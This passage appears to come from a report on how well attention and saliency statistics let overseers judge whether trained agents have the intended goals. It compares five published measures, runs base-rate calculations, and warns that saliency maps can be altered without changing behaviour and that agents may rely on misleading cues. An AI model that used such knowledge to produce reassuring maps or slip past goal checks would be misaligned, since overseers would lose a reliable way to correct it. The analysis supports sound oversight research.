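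The method also learns from what the policy already relies on. If that includes a misleading cue that helps it predict the demonstrations, blurring the cue will make its predictions worse, and training may then direct even more attention to the cue. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such biases can persist.

An overseer should know which attention measures influenced training, including any that developers used to choose between finished agents. Evidence that a statistic is trustworthy has to come from agents trained in the same way. Testing the agent in a changed environment is a better final check than producing another saliency map. Researchers can alter a network's saliency maps without changing its behaviour, so a reassuring map is weak evidence if someone had a reason to produce it.

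### How the published statistics compare

The table compares five statistics that measure attention to labelled regions.

| Statistic | Corrects for region size | Separately trained agents | Baseline before training | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative relevance in Breakout (Lapuschkin and colleagues) | Yes | 6 | Early copies of the same agents | No |
| h-profile (Beylier and colleagues) | No, though the 2024 version used means | 3 to 50 per condition | Untrained agents | Bricks recoloured; choice between two balls |
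| Nuisance Mass Ratio (Zhang and colleagues) | No | Apparently 1 | None | New tasks, but no separate test of the background |
| Saliency inside answer boxes (Gong and colleagues) | No | Apparently 1 per method | The model before further training | No |
| Attention weight on marked regions (Zhu and colleagues) | No | Apparently 1 per task and method | The policy before further training | Clutter and lighting, on one task |

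The h-profile has the most support, largely because its five safeguards include tests of behaviour. None of the five statistics has passed a test on agents that behave alike in training but have different known goals. The two-ball Pong experiment comes closest to such a test, but the different rewards also changed how the agents played. No one has shown that any of the five statistics improves on predictions from behavioural records.

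### What an overseer can use them for now

The evidence supports using attention statistics to generate hypotheses, as with the displayed scores in the two-ball Pong game. If a hypothesis turns out to be wrong, the only loss is the time spent testing it.

Attention statistics can also flag possible shortcuts, especially those that rely on a visible cue a sound agent would have no reason to depend on. An overseer who has many agents and can test only a few could reasonably start with those whose attention is unusual.

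Certifying that an agent has the right goal requires much stronger evidence than choosing which agents to test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents have a wrong goal, and a statistic flags 80% of these and 10% of the others. It would flag 40 agents with a wrong goal and 95 with the right one. About 30% of the flagged agents would have a wrong goal, compared with 5% of all agents, so they would be well worth testing. But the 865 unflagged agents would include 10 with a wrong goal, and the overseer would have no way to tell which they were.

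To be 95% confident that a statistic misses fewer than 1% of agents with a wrong goal, researchers would have to test it on about 300 such agents with no misses. Even then, the result would apply only to goals and training methods like those in the test. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) is also cautious, presenting its method as a tool for analysis, not a certificate of reliability. It warns that explanations can look plausible even when the model is unreliable or biased.
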